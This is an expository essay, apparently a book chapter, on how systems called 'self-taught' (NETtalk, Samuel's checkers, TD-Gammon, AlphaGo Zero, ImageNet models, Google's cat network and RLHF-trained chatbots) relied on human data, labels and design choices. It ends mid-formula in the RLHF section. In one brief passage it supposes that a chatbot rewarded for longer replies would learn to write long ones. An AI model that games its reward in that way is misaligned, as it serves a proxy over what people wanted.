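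A rough calculation in the 1987 paper is also evidence against the idea that the network memorised the dictionary. Small random changes to the weights did little harm, which suggested that each weight needed only about four bits of precision. On that basis, the standard network, with 80 hidden units, could store about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly 2,000,000. The network could only do well by exploiting regularities in English spelling, which nobody had programmed into it.

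Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked for those regularities in the hidden layer. They calculated how strongly each hidden unit responded, on average, to each of 79 letter-sound pairings, then grouped the pairings that produced similar patterns. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with entirely different final weights but nearly the same grouping.

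This is good evidence that the network organised the problem in a way nobody had programmed, but weaker evidence that it discovered vowels, because the output code already described vowels by their height in the mouth and consonants by features such as "stop" and "nasal". The targets for the two classes therefore already differed at the first training step. The paper acknowledges that the experimenters chose how to represent letters and sounds. It adds that the network had no knowledge specific to English and could have learned any language with the same letters and phonemes, which is true as long as somebody supplied the transcriptions.

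NETtalk is therefore "self-taught" in only the first of the three senses, that nobody wrote the rules. Even that needs a small qualification for the dictionary. A program that drafts phonemes from spelling must contain pronunciation rules, however crude, and somebody wrote them. Those rules were never part of the network, but they helped produce the answers it learned from. *NetTalk Corpus* gives no figure for how much of the draft survived the corrections. The qualification doesn't apply to the tape, which came from the child's transcript.

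### "Overnight"

The claim about speed was roughly right for the computer. The first report on the project was Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1986), *NETtalk*. The editors who reprinted it in an anthology wrote that training on the transcript took about 12 hours of processor time on a VAX, a common laboratory computer. The 1987 paper mentions "a few days" for training a network with a seven-letter window, so not every run finished overnight.

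Sejnowski had an obvious reason to stress the speed. The editors describe DECtalk as a complex rule-based system that had taken years to develop, whereas NETtalk was a small network that produced intelligible speech after a night's computing. The contrast would have remained in a fuller account, since even the dictionary's 250 hours are far short of several years. But the comparison makes NETtalk look somewhat better than it should, because NETtalk did only part of DECtalk's job and used DECtalk for the rest. "Overnight" counts only the time after the answers were ready, which is a fair way to time a computer. It is misleading next to "taught itself", because a listener will naturally assume that the whole job took one night.

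It would be wrong to make too much of one sentence from a magazine's report of a talk, especially since Sejnowski was introducing a tape, not describing a method. He did not hide the method from the reporter. About halfway through the *Popular Science* article, she explains that the program compared each output with a correct letter-to-phoneme translation and used the error to adjust the connections. Sejnowski says there that the network picks up the regular pattern "as we change the weights to minimize error", a description that includes the people who teach it.

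The anthology's editors likewise write that Sejnowski and Rosenberg "taught the system both isolated words and continuous speech". They were writing for people who might want to build such a network and would need to know that it required transcribed speech.

The article's opening scene is nevertheless what most readers would remember, and one of its later details turns the facts around. After training on 1,000 words, it reports, NETtalk "developed a 20,000-word dictionary" within a week. People developed the dictionary. The network learned to reproduce about 90% of its phonemes. The writer may only have meant that NETtalk's vocabulary grew to that size, but a reader would have no way of knowing that the dictionary came first. (The article also halves the child's transcript, to 500 words.)

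### The babbling tape

Sejnowski played the tape at a number of meetings. The audience at Columbia heard what the magazine calls baby talk, repeated until it became ten distinct words, and broke into applause. The anthology's editors call the tape "developmental" and put the word in quotation marks.

The network did learn in stages. According to the 1987 paper, it first learned to tell vowels from consonants, but produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. Next it learned the boundaries between words, and the output resembled made-up words. After a few passes through the text, many of the words were intelligible, and after ten the whole text was understandable.

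The audience also heard a machine speak a child's conversation and improve as it went along. It resembled a baby learning to talk, partly because the text happened to be a child's. But a baby babbles while listening to people and to itself, and NETtalk received only letters and codes, never sound. It probably babbled because a sort of average vowel gives the smallest error when a network can distinguish vowels from consonants but not one vowel from another.

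Sejnowski and Rosenberg had better grounds than the tape for comparing the network with people. The network's error rate fell along a curve like the one psychologists find when people practise a skill. Like people, it remembered new words better when training on them alternated with training on old ones. It also took longer to learn the soft c of "cent" than the hard c of "cab", and children have similar trouble. But the hard c appeared about twice as often in the training words, so the order in which the network learned the two sounds may owe as much to the word list as to any similarity to how children learn.

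They did not push the comparison far. They wrote that NETtalk was too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read, because children learn to talk first and already understand many words when they start reading. They also noted that people often learn by imitation. Children hear many good examples, according to the 1988 chapter, and nobody corrects all their mistakes. NETtalk had a correction available for every letter it read, so it was supervised more closely than a child is.

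The tape began once the transcript was ready, so listeners heard the learning but none of this preparation. The perceptron's slide projector, with its drilled holes, had similarly left the preparation out. NETtalk reached a wider audience on *Today*, the American breakfast programme. A machine's progress from babble to speech suits a few minutes of airtime better than somebody deciding which letter of "eighth" should lose its sound.

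Not all newspapers and magazines of the time described these machines as teaching themselves. The *New York Times* headed its piece of 16 August 1988 "Learning, Then Talking", which is more modest than its headline about the perceptron thirty years earlier. Late in 1988, Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, described the scientist's dream of a computer that could "even learn by example". Unlike "teach itself", that phrase at least prompts readers to ask where the examples come from.

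Later accounts have been generous in other ways. The Salk Institute, where Sejnowski now works, credits him with creating "the first text-to-speech program", although NETtalk needed an existing one to produce speech. When *Popular Science* reprinted its article for the magazine's 150th anniversary, it explained in a new introduction that what neural networks still lacked in 1989 was data, the "labeled and unlabeled" information that today's networks "inhale to train themselves".

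## Game programs that learn by playing themselves

People had to prepare the correct sound for every letter NETtalk read. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no such prepared answers. The rules determine who has won, the program uses the result to change how it plays, and it can repeat this unattended for millions of games. Researchers call this self-play, and it is the case where "self-taught" is closest to true. The best argument for the term is that some of these programs became stronger than anyone who could have taught them, and chose moves that experts had believed to be wrong.

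### Checkers: Alpha against Beta

The checkers program of 1959, whose creator had to fix the sign of one term, chooses a move by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score is a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + (weight × feature) + (weight × feature) + …

A feature is something the program can count, such as the number of central squares a side holds. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* lists 38 features besides the piece advantage. The program uses 16 at a time and keeps the rest in reserve. Samuel based many of them loosely on the ideas of expert players and came across others more or less by accident. He wanted the program to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to get it to.

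The program plays against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changes its weights during a game, while Beta keeps the same ones throughout. At each turn, Alpha compares the score it gave the position one turn earlier with a score it gets by looking ahead from the current position. If the newer score is higher, the old one was probably too low, so the features that raised it should have more weight and those that lowered it less. The program moves a feature that repeatedly proves uninformative to the bottom of the reserve list and replaces it with another. When Alpha wins, Beta receives its weights. When Alpha has failed three times, the program sets Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it doesn't stay stuck.

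The program therefore corrects each score toward a later score of its own, and nobody tells it which move was right. If it only had to match its own later scores, it could do so by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which is Samuel's example. The piece-advantage term, which the program cannot alter, prevents this by tying the score to something that matters in the game.

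Samuel also had recorded games by checkers masters. The program could play through one of these, rating the possible moves at each point before making the master's move, and he measured the agreement like this:

agreement = (L − H) / (L + H)

L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the master's move, and H is the number it rated above. If there are ten legal moves and the program ranks the master's third, L is 7, H is 2 and the agreement is (7 − 2)/(7 + 2), or about 0.56. Samuel used this only to test Alpha, with the learning switched off. But the masters' moves influenced the play of an earlier version, which memorised positions instead of adjusting weights, though only through his choice of scoring formula. He tried several and kept the one that agreed with the masters best, at about 0.6 against 0.2 for the worst.

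Opponents described Samuel's program as a better-than-average player after it had played 28 games against itself, although it still couldn't win a certain ending with two kings against one. Its progress was erratic, so Samuel looked for the causes and changed the program, for instance by having it replace features once every 32 moves instead of every eight. He set a good example by disclosing what he gave the machine: "only the rules of the game, a sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features whose weights and signs it had to find.

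### Backgammon with and without a teacher

Gerald Tesauro built some backgammon programs that learned from an expert and others that learned by playing themselves, so the two methods can be compared unusually directly. He began with Sejnowski, of NETtalk. Their paper, *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, describes 3,202 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, had scored moves from −100 to +100. He couldn't score every legal move, so the program sometimes gave unscored moves a random target between −65 and +35, because a move the expert had ignored was assumed more likely to be bad than good. Tesauro and Sejnowski knew that a network could in principle learn from wins and losses instead, but that had worked much less well until then, partly, they thought, because a teacher provides much more information.

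Scoring moves one by one is laborious and unnatural for an expert, who normally just picks the best one. Tesauro therefore used 400 games he had played against himself, and trained a network to rate the position he had chosen above each of the alternatives (*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*). His program Neurogammon also learned from recorded expert games, probably including these. It won all five of its matches at the Computer Olympiad in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament (Tesauro, 1989, *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*).

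Its successor, TD-Gammon, had no expert games to learn from. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains how the program uses its own next estimate as the target for the current one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.50, and at 0.56 one move later. The difference is 0.06, and the program adjusts its weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one:

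change in weights = rate × (next estimate − current estimate) × sum of (λ^k × gradient k moves ago)

The gradient measures how each weight affects the estimate for a given position. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the correction applies to earlier positions. If λ is 0.5, the current position counts in full, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Without that result, the network would only learn to make its estimates consistent with each other.

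The weights were random at first, so both sides moved at random, and games that normally last 50 to 60 moves could take thousands. Even so, after 200,000 games, a network that received only the number of pieces at each point on the board played about as well as Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from an expert's moves and had hand-built features that encoded expert ideas. The new network had neither, so its performance is strong evidence that it could learn without a teacher.

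But the TD-Gammon that became famous, from version 1.0 onwards, used the features Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon, and it played far better than Neurogammon had. Version 1.0 lost only 13 points in 51 games against three of the world's leading players. Version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. It is hard to say how much of the later versions' strength came from the features, because those versions also had more training and a short look-ahead search.

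The features gave the network information such as how likely a piece is to be hit, but it still had to learn when the risk is worth taking. Some of what it learned could not have come from experts, because it contradicted what they believed. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by slotting, a gamble that leaves a piece exposed in the hope of gaining a valuable point. TD-Gammon's estimates favoured a different move. A few leading players tried it and did well, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

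Tesauro (1994) called his program "self-teaching" in the title of *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, but his abstract separates what the network achieved with no built-in knowledge from what the added features contributed. The trade publication Tech Monitor was also careful, reporting that the "self-teaching" program came with the rules, the objectives and the layout of the board.

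### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. It had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the human games. It learns as follows:

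1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for every move, along with an estimate, from −1 to 1, of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search follows 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
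4. When the game ends, the program applies the rules and records +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's proportions and its estimates closer to the result.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 attempts on it. The new target for that move is 1,200/1,600 = 0.75. If the network estimated the outcome at 0.1 and the player goes on to win, the target for the estimate is 1. The loss adds up both kinds of error:

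loss = (result − estimate)² − sum of (search proportion × log of network probability) + a small penalty for large weights

Here the first part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network does alone. A better network then improves the next search, so the targets keep improving as the program does.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer test of what human games contribute, because Master had the same network design and learning method but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won that match 89 games to 11. These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human examples. The match against Master is weaker evidence that the examples do harm, because Master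 also had hand-built features and some older components.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play program, AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variants nobody had known. It was late to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn almost at once. A program with a human teacher is unlikely to have learned things in that order.

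### Marcus's objection

Announcing DeepMind's Go program in *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it "becomes its own teacher" and is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Marcus (2018) objects to the second claim, and to the claim that the program started as a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argues that intelligent systems, like babies, need a good deal of built-in structure. He points out that programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and the tree search, so it learned neither. They also chose convolutional layers, a network design that helps to recognise a pattern wherever it occurs on the board, and wrote code that uses the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected. DeepMind left that code out of its chess program because chess lacks this symmetry,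 and Marcus infers that people used their knowledge of each game to decide what to build in.

The DeepMind paper itself lists the rules, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge that the program uses, and its measurements support Marcus's view of how much design matters. Replacing an older type of network with a newer one raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Without its search, the fully trained program's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo. Marcus also suspects that DeepMind tried an earlier system with less built-in structure on Go and did not report its failure, but he offers no evidence for this.

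None of these contributions, however, gives the program the answer to any position. The rules of Go determine only which moves are legal, and every human beginner gets them too. The search is a method for working out answers, and a rotated position is a second copy of a problem the program still has to solve. Marcus himself accepts that AlphaGo Zero needs no library of human games and generates its own training data. He and DeepMind disagree mainly about what counts as knowledge. "Without human knowledge" is too strong if it includes knowing how to build a Go program, but "without human answers" would have been accurate.

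The programs compare as follows on the three senses of "self-taught", where "rules" means rules for playing well, not the rules of the game:

| Program | Nobody wrote the rules | Nobody supplied the right answers | Nobody chose the goal, the data or the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program (Alpha) | Partly: he wrote the features and fixed one term | Yes | No |
| Neurogammon | Yes, apart from some hand-built features | No | No |
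| TD-Gammon, board only | Yes | Yes | No |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 and later | Yes, apart from some hand-built features | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | No |

The self-play programs produced their own training games, but people decided which game to play, what counted as winning and how to test the result.

### Why it works for games

Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack known rules. Exact rules let a computer simulate the game, and a definite goal lets it score the result. Practice then requires only computing time. Tesauro contrasts this with financial markets, where a program may have only a fixed stock of past data to learn from.

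DeepMind made some adjustments even for Go. Human players normally stop once they agree on who owns which territory, and their usual scoring methods are not well defined if a game ends before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind therefore trained the program with a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any final position, and cut games off after 722 moves. In a game without chance, a program playing itself may also see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself. Tesauro credits the dice with helping to prevent this in backgammon, and DeepMind added random noise to its program's search.

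Silver and colleagues write that their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game. News coverage can easily leave out that limit. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) refers to artificial intelligence in general and does not mention Go. The article says the program had no training by humans, which is fair in the sense that people gave it no examples of play, but a reader could easily think the headline also applies to a program that holds conversations.

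When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, no rule determines a winner. A developer could invent a rule, such as that the longer reply wins, but the program would then learn to write long replies. A strong move in Go is strong regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but the quality of a reply depends on what the person asking wanted, so somebody has to judge it or build a model that predicts how people would. (Computers can check the answers to some questions, as in mathematics and programming, and developers use such checks to train language models.) Self-play alone couldn't produce a human language either. Two programs that started from random symbols and scored points for understanding each other might well develop a code that worked for them, but nothing would steer it toward English, because English words get their meanings from how people use them.

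## Image recognition: crowd labelling and the 2012 cat network

No rule determines whether a photograph shows a Burmese cat, so programs that recognise objects have mostly learned from labels. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from the postcodes on American mail. They needed a few thousand examples, which a small team could label easily because almost anyone can read a digit. Twenty years later, researchers who wanted programs to recognise most things that have an English noun needed millions of labels, and they paid strangers on the internet to supply them.

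The result was ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

### From dictionary to dataset

Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton University, led the ImageNet project. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". The people who compiled WordNet had therefore defined the available categories before anyone looked at a picture.

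In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe finding pictures by entering each category's synonyms into several image search engines, which return at most about a thousand results per query. To get more, they added broader words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but most were wrong. Li (2010) reported in a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, that only 26% of the candidates for mammals showed the right animal. The figure was 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 4% for walruses.

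People had to throw out the rest. Li estimated the work like this:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checkers ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds

That is about 19 years of nonstop work, or 80 years of 40-hour weeks. The team tried undergraduates first and found them too expensive, then considered having software do part of the sorting. Li and Deng (2017) explain in *Where have we been?* that they dropped that idea because datasets made by machines "can only match the best algorithms of the time". No program could yet produce answers as good as people's.

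In the summer of 2008 the ImageNet team came across Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks that anyone who signs up can do for a small payment. Amazon had launched it in 2005, four years after filing for a patent, according to the research group New Design Congress. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million in December and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng put the workforce at 49,000 people in 167 countries. Wired (2019) reports that the workers evaluated 160 million candidate images, so roughly one in eleven ended up in the collection.

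### Voting on a Burmese cat

Each worker saw a definition of a category, a link to Wikipedia and a page of candidate images, and clicked on the images that fitted. Workers were told to accept an object even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Some did not read the definitions, which mattered for words with unexpected meanings, such as "keyboard", which in one of WordNet's senses is a rack of hooks for hanging keys. Li's team added a quiz on the definition to catch workers who had not read it.

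Several workers judged each image independently, and the team kept the image only if enough of them said yes. The number required depended on the category. Deng and colleagues print the answers of six workers who looked for a Burmese cat in three pictures. All six said yes to one picture, four to another, and three to the last.

To set the rule for a category, the team first had at least ten workers vote on each image in a small sample. From those votes they calculated how likely an image was to be good after a given set of answers:

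| Votes | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

They then collected votes on every other image until its probability passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a picture of a cat would be accepted after two workers said yes, while a picture of a Burmese cat would need more than three yes votes, even if nobody voted no.

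The only evidence Deng and colleagues describe for these probabilities is the larger vote on the sample. A "good" image therefore seems to mean one that ten or more workers would accept, and the table predicts a large group's vote from a small group's.

### How votes became "ground truth"

The finished dataset records the outcome of a vote but not the split. A picture that divided the workers can get the same label as one that everyone accepted, and both labels are treated as correct in training and testing. "Ground truth" is therefore the product of a definition, a set of instructions and a voting rule. Some disagreement came from carelessness and the rule rightly removed it, but some was informative. In a 2009 conference poster, the ImageNet team analysed how far the workers' votes diverged from one category to another.

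The labels were good by the team's own measure. A separate group of people checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found 99.7% of the images correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images and found five errors, the same rate of accuracy. But checkers can only catch mistakes they can recognize, and several people who cannot tell two species apart may well agree on the wrong label. A later review of the wildlife categories in ImageNet's best-known subset estimated that 12% of the labels were wrong, with more than 90% wrong in some categories.

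The researchers sometimes got annotators to agree by changing the category. An earlier image-recognition contest had a category called "potted plant", which annotators found unusually hard to apply consistently. When Russakovsky and colleagues prepared a similar task for the crowd, they replaced it with "flower pot", a more concrete object. This was sensible, but it means that the category's boundary was partly determined by what paid strangers could agree on quickly.

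A narrower definition cannot fix every category. WordNet's nouns for people include "bad person", and ImageNet filed photographs under it. Even if workers had voted unanimously for this label, it would have been baseless, because a photograph of a face contains no evidence of bad character. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to this and to worse labels, and ImageNet's creators removed about half of the images of people from their site. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) discusses the two criteria that the creators later used to filter these categories, "safety" and "imageability". Imageability means, in effect, whether a picture can show the thing at all, which the voting procedure had mostly left to the workers to judge.

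### Google's cat network

Soon after workers labelled the images in ImageNet, a team at Google and Stanford University tried to do without labels. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They presented the work at a conference in Edinburgh in June 2012.

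The network learned by copying. Its first layer of units turned a small patch of the picture into a set of numbers, and the program tried to rebuild the patch from those numbers. The loss was in essence:

loss = sum of (rebuilt pixel − original pixel)² + 0.1 × sum of pooled outputs

If a pixel has a value of 0.8 and the program rebuilds it as 0.6, the squared difference adds 0.04 to the loss. The program checks its output against the original picture, so nobody has to label the picture.

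The second part of the formula makes the units more useful. A pooling unit combines several neighbouring units by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Two units with outputs of 3 and 4 add √(9 + 16) = 5 to the total that training minimises if they share a pool, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in separate pools. Training therefore favours putting units that tend to be active together into one pool. The pooling unit then responds to any of several related patterns, such as an edge in slightly different positions. Le and colleagues stacked three such stages, each using the output of the one before, and hoped that units near the top would respond to whole objects.

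Some did, but nothing in the network indicated which ones. To find a unit for cats, the researchers used labelled pictures:

1. They assembled 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, which they took from ImageNet.
2. They ran all of them through the trained network and recorded each unit's output.
3. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest output, and counted how often "above the threshold" matched the label "cat".
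4. They kept the best threshold for each unit, and then the best unit in the network.

The best-performing unit became known as the "cat neuron". People's labels had determined which unit that was and the threshold above which its output counted as a yes. The researchers had also chosen to look for cats because they knew cats were common on YouTube.

A sceptic might suspect that the labels did all the work, since with enough units to choose from, one of them will match any set of labels fairly well by luck. Le and colleagues ran a control that largely answers this. They searched the same network in the same way before any training, when its weights were still random:

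| Test pictures | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

Picking the best unit by luck added about one percentage point to accuracy for cats, and training added nearly nine, so the network had become sensitive to cat faces without anyone labelling a cat. But it was not very good at detecting them. The cat neuron got 75 of every 100 test pictures right, while always answering "no" would get about 65.

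What the network could learn also depended on what people filmed and uploaded, and on which frames the researchers used. When they removed training pictures that contained human faces, the accuracy of the best face unit fell from 81.7% to 72.5%.

### The result that did use labels

The paper's other main result was a test on ImageNet, and here labels took part in the training itself. Le and colleagues began with a network that had learned from YouTube frames and ImageNet pictures without labels. They added a classifier for each category on top, then trained first the classifiers and afterwards the whole network on labelled ImageNet images. As a control, they trained the same design from random weights, using only the labelled images. The results below show how often each system named the right category:

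| Version of ImageNet | Best earlier result | Labelled images only | Unlabelled training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The abstract highlights the improvement from 9.3% to 15.8%, a relative gain of 70%. About two-thirds of that improvement came from the large network and the labels, without unlabelled training. With 10,000 categories, however, the network beat the earlier record only after unlabelled training. Learning without labels added two or three percentage points in both cases, so it usefully supplemented millions of human judgements but did not replace them.

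### "Taught itself to recognize cats"

Markoff (2012) covered the work in the *New York Times* under the headline *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*. The network actually ran on 1,000 computers, which had 16,000 processor cores between them. Markoff wrote that the researchers turned the network loose on the internet "to learn on its own" and that it "taught itself to recognize cats". He quoted Jeff Dean, one of the Google researchers, as saying that they never told it "during the training" that something was a cat. Dean's qualification was accurate, because the researchers introduced labels after the training.

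"Taught itself" accurately describes how the cat neuron arose, in the sense that nobody supplied the answers. "Recognize" is more doubtful, because the network produced a unit that tended to be more active for cat faces, and the researchers recognised it as a cat detector. The network's task was to rebuild video frames, and the researchers were the ones looking for cats. Markoff reverses these roles when he jokes that Google's "brain" did what millions of people do on YouTube and looked for cats.

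In the same paragraph as "taught itself", the article reports that the network roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier efforts on a list of 20,000 objects. The actual gain was 70%, and the article does not mention that it came from training on labelled images. It explains that commercial systems usually learn from human labels, but contrasts them with Google's. A reader would naturally conclude that the network had also achieved this result by teaching itself.

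Google's own announcement was clearer on this point. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, wrote that they had used unlabelled data to "augment a much more limited set of labeled data". They also used "self-taught learning", already a technical term for learning features from unlabelled data, and explained it. Other outlets repeated the phrase without the explanation. Owano (2012), in *Google team*, wrote on the science news site Phys.org that the network had "successfully taught itself on its own". Smithsonian Magazine's headline, *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, made a stronger claim than its article, which described "little human supervision".

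### The network that won

Later in 2012 a different network changed the field, and it depended on labels for both training and testing. Since 2010 ImageNet's creators had run an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled training images. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and it failed if none matched the label. The winning program's failure rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, and its success persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

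Published accounts mostly focused on the programs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) naturally opens with the network's design, giving the numbers of layers, neurons and adjustable parameters. That November, the *Times* attributed the news to the growing speed and accuracy of deep-learning programs in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012). The magazine *Communications of the ACM* did call the winning network "supervised", but most people other than specialists would not know from this term that it learned from labels.

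The emphasis on design had some basis, since every team in the contest had the same labelled images and only one won by such a margin. But the method was not new. Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* that a network with 60 million parameters needed far more data than earlier collections contained. Li and Deng, who helped create ImageNet, likewise describe their aim as shifting attention from models to "lots of data".

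Accounts of image recognition can credit the data without mentioning the people who labelled it. Denton and colleagues studied papers, slides and recorded talks by ImageNet's creators, and found that these materials do not disclose what the workers earned, which countries most of them lived in, or anything else about who they were. They argue that the creators treated workers as interchangeable, assuming that everyone sees alike, and settled disagreements by majority vote. In a 2010 slide, Li asked "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She answered on the next slides with survey figures showing that most Mechanical Turk workers did the work for extra money on top of a job, and that most earned less than $100 a week from it.

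The finding that facts about the workers' pay and origin are missing is well supported. The charge that workers were treated as interchangeable fits the voting rule, but the quiz and the extra votes for Burmese cats show that the team knew workers differed, at least in care and knowledge. Denton and colleagues' claim that the creators do not acknowledge the workers is too strong. The papers state that Mechanical Turk workers did the labelling, and the list of contributors at the end of Li and Deng's slides has 34 names followed by "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". The workers' own views are harder to establish because the history uses no texts by them, and few such texts exist.

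The contest later led to claims of "superhuman" vision. In 2015 the winning program failed on 3.57% of the pictures, against about 5% for a trained person. But the people taking the test had to match labels that other people had voted for, in categories that included 120 breeds of dog. Li and Deng list unfamiliarity with the categories as one cause of human error. Smits and Wevers (2021) object that such comparisons falsely oppose the program to human observers, since crowd workers' judgements went into both the program and the test.

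Labelling has since become an industry. In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) describe a shift from open platforms such as Mechanical Turk to companies that employ thousands of full-time annotators. Most of the 25 annotators they interviewed in India labelled images and video for self-driving cars.

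## How contractors' ratings shape chatbots

The question of how to regain enthusiasm for a career has no single right answer, unlike the question of whether a picture shows a Burmese cat. Companies that build chatbots therefore pay people to write good answers and to compare the ones a model produces. This work follows pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model is trained to predict the next word in books, articles, computer code and posts that people wrote for other readers.

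Pretraining produces a program that continues text and may not answer a request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had pretrained largely on text from the internet. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. They picked the example to make the point, but the output is understandable because a page that sets one writing exercise often sets several.

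### From a ranking to a reward

The usual remedy has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, and their examples include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. It works like this:

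1. The model writes several answers to the same request, or "prompt".
2. An annotator ranks the answers from best to worst.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score, so that answers people preferred get higher scores.
4. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

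The reward model stands in for the annotators because the last step uses far more answers than people could read. It learns from pairs of answers, and its loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

σ is the S-shaped curve that NETtalk's units used, 1/(1 + e^−x). It converts the gap between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Training then raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The 0.31 is "target − output" again, with the annotator's choice as a target of 1. If the scores had been reversed, the probability would have been 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the correction more than twice as large.

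The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, because a ranking shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the answers their annotators had written.

In the last step, the chatbot's reward is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from its earlier behaviour:

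reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

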